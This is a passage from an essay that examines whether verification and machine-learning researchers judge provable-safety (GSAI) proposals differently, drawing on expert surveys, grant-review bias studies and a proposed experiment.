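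Letting people choose what to rate can also raise a score when opinions do not differ between fields. Suppose that half of verification researchers and half of machine-learning researchers rate proofs 4, and the rest rate them 2. If everyone answers, the average is 3. If those who rate proofs 4 are three times as likely to choose the topic as those who rate them 2, the average is 3.5.

All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues took this as a strong signal for funders that useful opportunities exist. They may be right, since specialists know their areas best. But respondents were asked about subjects they had already chosen to work on, so high ratings would be expected whether they chose those subjects for good reasons or now have careers that depend on them.

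The samples are also small. The 546 assessments average about five per area, and only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, all giving it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, its promise score would have dropped from 21.25 to about 18.4, taking it out of the top five. O'Brien and colleagues tell readers to treat the results as directional.

The survey defined tractability by what $10 million could achieve in two years, and this definition matters even more for a programme like GSAI. Respondents considered eight areas highly important but not tractable on those terms. All eight were either security engineering, such as hardware that protects a model while it runs, or attempts to understand the inside of large models. ARIA gave Safeguarded AI a budget of £59 million, so a respondent could consider such work the most important in the field and still have to give it a low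 score for tractability. Two people might agree on what a proof can do but rank the research differently because one is thinking of a small grant and the other of a national programme.

The survey's last responses arrived on 4 March 2025, before machine-written proofs became easy to produce. If labour was the main obstacle, respondents should now rate anything involving proofs as more tractable, and the increase should be larger among those who know how much of the work was labour. Repeating the survey with the same respondents would be an easy way to test this.

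### Formal verification in ninth place

Gekker and colleagues interviewed their panel and then refined the results in a workshop. The panel ranked "formal verification of security properties" ninth in importance. It ranked a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first, better sharing of information about incidents second, rules for what AI agents may access third, and tools that help AI write more secure code fifth. A framework for managing the risks of AI agents came tenth.

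Formal verification was not among the top six items on a separate list for cost-effectiveness. A shared library of security guidance came first, which is unsurprising because a library costs little to build. The difference between the lists fits Hoare's and Kleppmann's view that proofs can be valuable but still a worse use of money than simpler measures. However, a ranking does not show how far apart its items are, so the panel could have considered the ninth item nearly as important as the third, or much less important.

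The item was narrow, covering mechanisms that provably prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI moving data out of a system without permission. Proving this is much closer to verifying seL4 than to proving that a strand of DNA is harmless. A panel drawn from AI, security and policy put the item in the top ten, which suggests that support for such proofs extends well beyond the people who write them. Critics such as Hatfield-Dodds also want them in the portfolio. The ranking does not show what the panel thinks of world models.

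It also combines everyone's judgements. The panel covered AI, cybersecurity, national security, technical research, policy and governance, so an even spread would have put only three or four people in each field. Comparing groups that small would reveal very little, because one person with an unusual opinion could make a whole discipline look enthusiastic.

The paper discloses its authors' commercial interests, so readers can also check whether career interest might explain the result. Everett Smith, one of the authors, co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the disclosure lists formal verification among the recommendations that could expand its market. But the panel determined the ranking. Researchers from another company, Irregular, which sells security testing and audits rather than proofs, helped to design the interviews and the workshop. Specifications for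 one of Irregular's services, security testing by simulated attackers, came second for cost-effectiveness, so commercial interest is a more plausible worry about that item than about formal verification. RAND, the research institute that arranged the review, told its independent reviewers about all these interests and asked them to look for features of the method that could favour the companies.

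### A comparison between disciplines

The August 2026 survey divides its 93 respondents by discipline. Thirty-two described their main research area as technical and 26 as sociotechnical, meaning that they study AI together with the people and institutions around it. Another 25 worked on governance and 10 on normative questions, such as ethics. Respondents rated how useful various human research methods are, from interviews to controlled experiments, and judged how well human and other methods would address four scenarios, which differed in how soon the harm might occur and how serious it would be. Bo and colleagues then interviewed 17 of the respondents at length.

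Researchers in all the disciplines valued human research, but technical researchers tended to value it less. They also collaborated less with other disciplines. These findings are the best evidence so far that AI safety researchers' fields are related to the kinds of evidence they prefer.

This doesn't show that formal-methods researchers and machine-learning researchers differ in the same way. Both would probably have chosen "technical", so the survey cannot separate the two sides of the GSAI dispute. The categories also describe people's current work, not what they studied. A programmer with a doctorate in program synthesis who now tests language models would be in the same group as someone who has trained neural networks since university.

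Bo and colleagues attribute the differences largely to incompatible ideas of evidence and to low familiarity with studies of people. The two explanations call for different remedies. A technical researcher who has never run an experiment with people may overestimate the difficulties, and a short course might correct this. Another may know the methods well and still believe that 20 interviews cannot establish a general fact, and more information would not change that belief. Both could give the same usefulness rating, so the rating alone does not show which explanation applies.

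The interviews make the division look less sharp. Several technical researchers criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to one number that a model can optimise, and one called a scale from 0 to 100 "totally arbitrary". Formal methods researchers similarly complain that a good average score can hide the one case that matters, although the interviewees wanted to talk to people affected by AI rather than prove theorems. Respondents also reported that a shortage of time, money and participants limited their human research more than anything else. A laboratory may therefore publish benchmarks because they need fewer resources than human studies, so what researchers do is an unreliable guide to what they think is good evidence.

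Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference that brings several disciplines together. People who dislike working with other fields are less likely to attend, so the gap may be larger in the wider community than in their sample. The groups were also small, with 32 and 26 people. If opinion on a yes-or-no question were about evenly divided, the groups would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The researchers also have a stake in the answer, since a survey with interviews is itself human research.

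Researchers in explainable AI spent years building tools that show why a model gave a particular answer, assuming this would help people make better decisions. Later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on the model too much and make worse decisions. The tools could meet their technical specification and still fail at their purpose. A verification researcher who never asks users what they need can make the same mistake.

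### Whether experts favour their own subject

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl, 2016) reports that reviewers in a real competition for medical research grants gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training made people favour familiar methods.

Boudreau and colleagues had 142 researchers each score 15 proposals, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured how close each reviewer was to a proposal's subject by comparing the proposal's subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own publications. Normally an organiser decides who reviews what, and may send a risky proposal to someone known to be sympathetic. Boudreau and colleagues assigned the proposals at random, so a difference between close and distant reviewers could not come from an organiser's choices. Reviewers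 did not know who had written the proposals.

Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The four researchers concluded that neither random error nor self-interest explained this pattern. A natural explanation is that specialists notice more of a proposal's faults. Hatfield-Dodds and the commenter who had studied program synthesis fit this explanation, since both used their knowledge of verification to identify what a GSAI proof would have to assume. Reviewers also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. GSAI is an unusual combination of verification, machine learning and control, so reviewers from all three fields might give it low scores partly because it is new to them.

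The experiment cannot show whether the harsher scores were more accurate. Li (2017) studied that question in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, using about 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, and measured the quality of applications by the publications and citations that followed. Permanent members of NIH review committees have more influence than temporary ones, so Li compared applicants who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent ones. She treated it as evidence of bias if two applications were equally good but the one with more of these permanent reviewers did better.

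Li found that reviewers were both more biased and better informed about work in their own area. Their knowledge helped slightly more than their bias hurt. She warned that excluding reviewers with a connection to the subject could make funding decisions worse.

An invented example shows how both can be true. A funder can support two of four projects. The two about proofs have true values of 7 and 5, and the two about interpretability have true values of 6.5 and 5.5. A specialist in proofs judges all four accurately but adds one point to each proof project, giving scores of 8, 6, 6.5 and 5.5. The funder then picks the projects worth 7 and 6.5, the best possible pair, for a total of 13.5. An unbiased outsider who can't tell the proof projects apart gives each of them a 6. The funder then picks the interpretability project worth 6.5 and one of the proof projects at random, for an average total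 of 12.5. But if the specialist adds two points instead of one, the funder picks both proof projects, and the total is only 12.

The specialist ranks the two proof projects correctly in every case, because the bonus applies equally to both and distorts only comparisons with other kinds of work. By the same reasoning, a verification researcher could be the best judge of which proof project to fund but an unreliable judge of whether proofs deserve funding more than interpretability does. Much of the argument about GSAI is about the second decision.

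The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether closeness helps or hurts a proposal, but their settings differed. NIH reviewers know the applicants' names, and a reviewer who builds on an applicant's work may gain if that line of research gets more money. In the blind competition, reviewers who shared a proposal's subject had no such connection to a known colleague. The public dispute about GSAI resembles NIH review in this respect, since everyone knows who wrote the position paper. Both studies also covered only biomedical research, where reviewers largely agree on what an experiment is. Machine learning and formal methods are further apart than two branches of medicine, so either effect could be much larger or smaller there.

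### How often safety researchers agree at all

A difference between fields means little without a measure of how much people in the same field differ. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton collected experts' judgements about which of two AI safety proposals was better, to test whether AI models have research taste. They estimated that a human judge would agree with the experts' labels on 77 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

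Human judges would therefore depart from the labels in almost a quarter of cases. Suppose a later study found that verification researchers and machine-learning researchers chose differently on 30 per cent of pairs. If two people from the same field also chose differently on 23 per cent, only the remaining 7 points could reflect a difference between the fields. The public exchanges about GSAI have no such baseline. Two physicists or two testing experts might have disagreed as much as Hatfield-Dodds and Omohundro do, so their disagreement may not stem from their different careers.

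### The missing experiment

No study has yet asked people with different training to rate the same proof-based proposal before and after seeing the same evidence. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar exercise on AI risk in general. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics examined one another's arguments. Afterwards, the typical estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent in the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Neither group had changed its estimate much, so missing information was evidently not the main cause of their disagreement. But the organisers chose the participants for their opinions, and the worried ones were specialists while most of the sceptics were expert forecasters, so the result can't isolate the effect of training.

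A study of provable safety might use a proposed gatekeeper for the controller of an electricity grid. Participants from formal methods, control theory and machine learning would receive the specification, the proof, the world model's assumptions and the test records. They would separately rate the claims that the proof is valid, that the model is accurate enough, that the specification covers the failures that matter, and that the project is worth its cost.

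Everyone would then read the same further evidence, such as the effort seL4 took, the errors in CLEVER's specifications and the current price of machine-written proofs, and rate the claims again. If the gap narrowed, that would point to differences in knowledge. If it remained even after participants agreed on the facts, they would probably be applying different standards of evidence. To check whether career interests affected the ratings, the organisers would collect some answers anonymously and some as bets.

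The organisers could test whether a proposal's stated source biases participants' scores. They could tell half the participants, chosen at random, that a proposal came from a verification group, and tell the other half that the same proposal came from a machine-learning laboratory. Any consistent difference in the scores would then come from the label.

Comparing ratings between two fields would not need a very large sample. If individual ratings typically vary by one point, about 63 people from each field would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point. Garavel and colleagues got 130 formal-methods experts to answer 30 questions. O'Brien and colleagues received only 53 replies to 515 invitations, so AI researchers would probably be harder to recruit. Measuring how much the gap changes after people read the evidence would take more participants if different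 people gave the ratings before and after, and fewer if the same people gave both.

Even this experiment could not show that training caused the initial difference, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to doctorates. Changes in university courses could partly address this problem. Garavel and colleagues reported that many universities were cutting back their teaching of formal methods, probably because students found it too difficult. Where a department dropped a compulsory course, researchers could ask students who enrolled just before and just after the change to judge the grid proposal. The two groups should be similar in most other ways. If those who had taken the course judged the proposal differently, the course would be a likely cause, because none of the students had chosen whether to take it.
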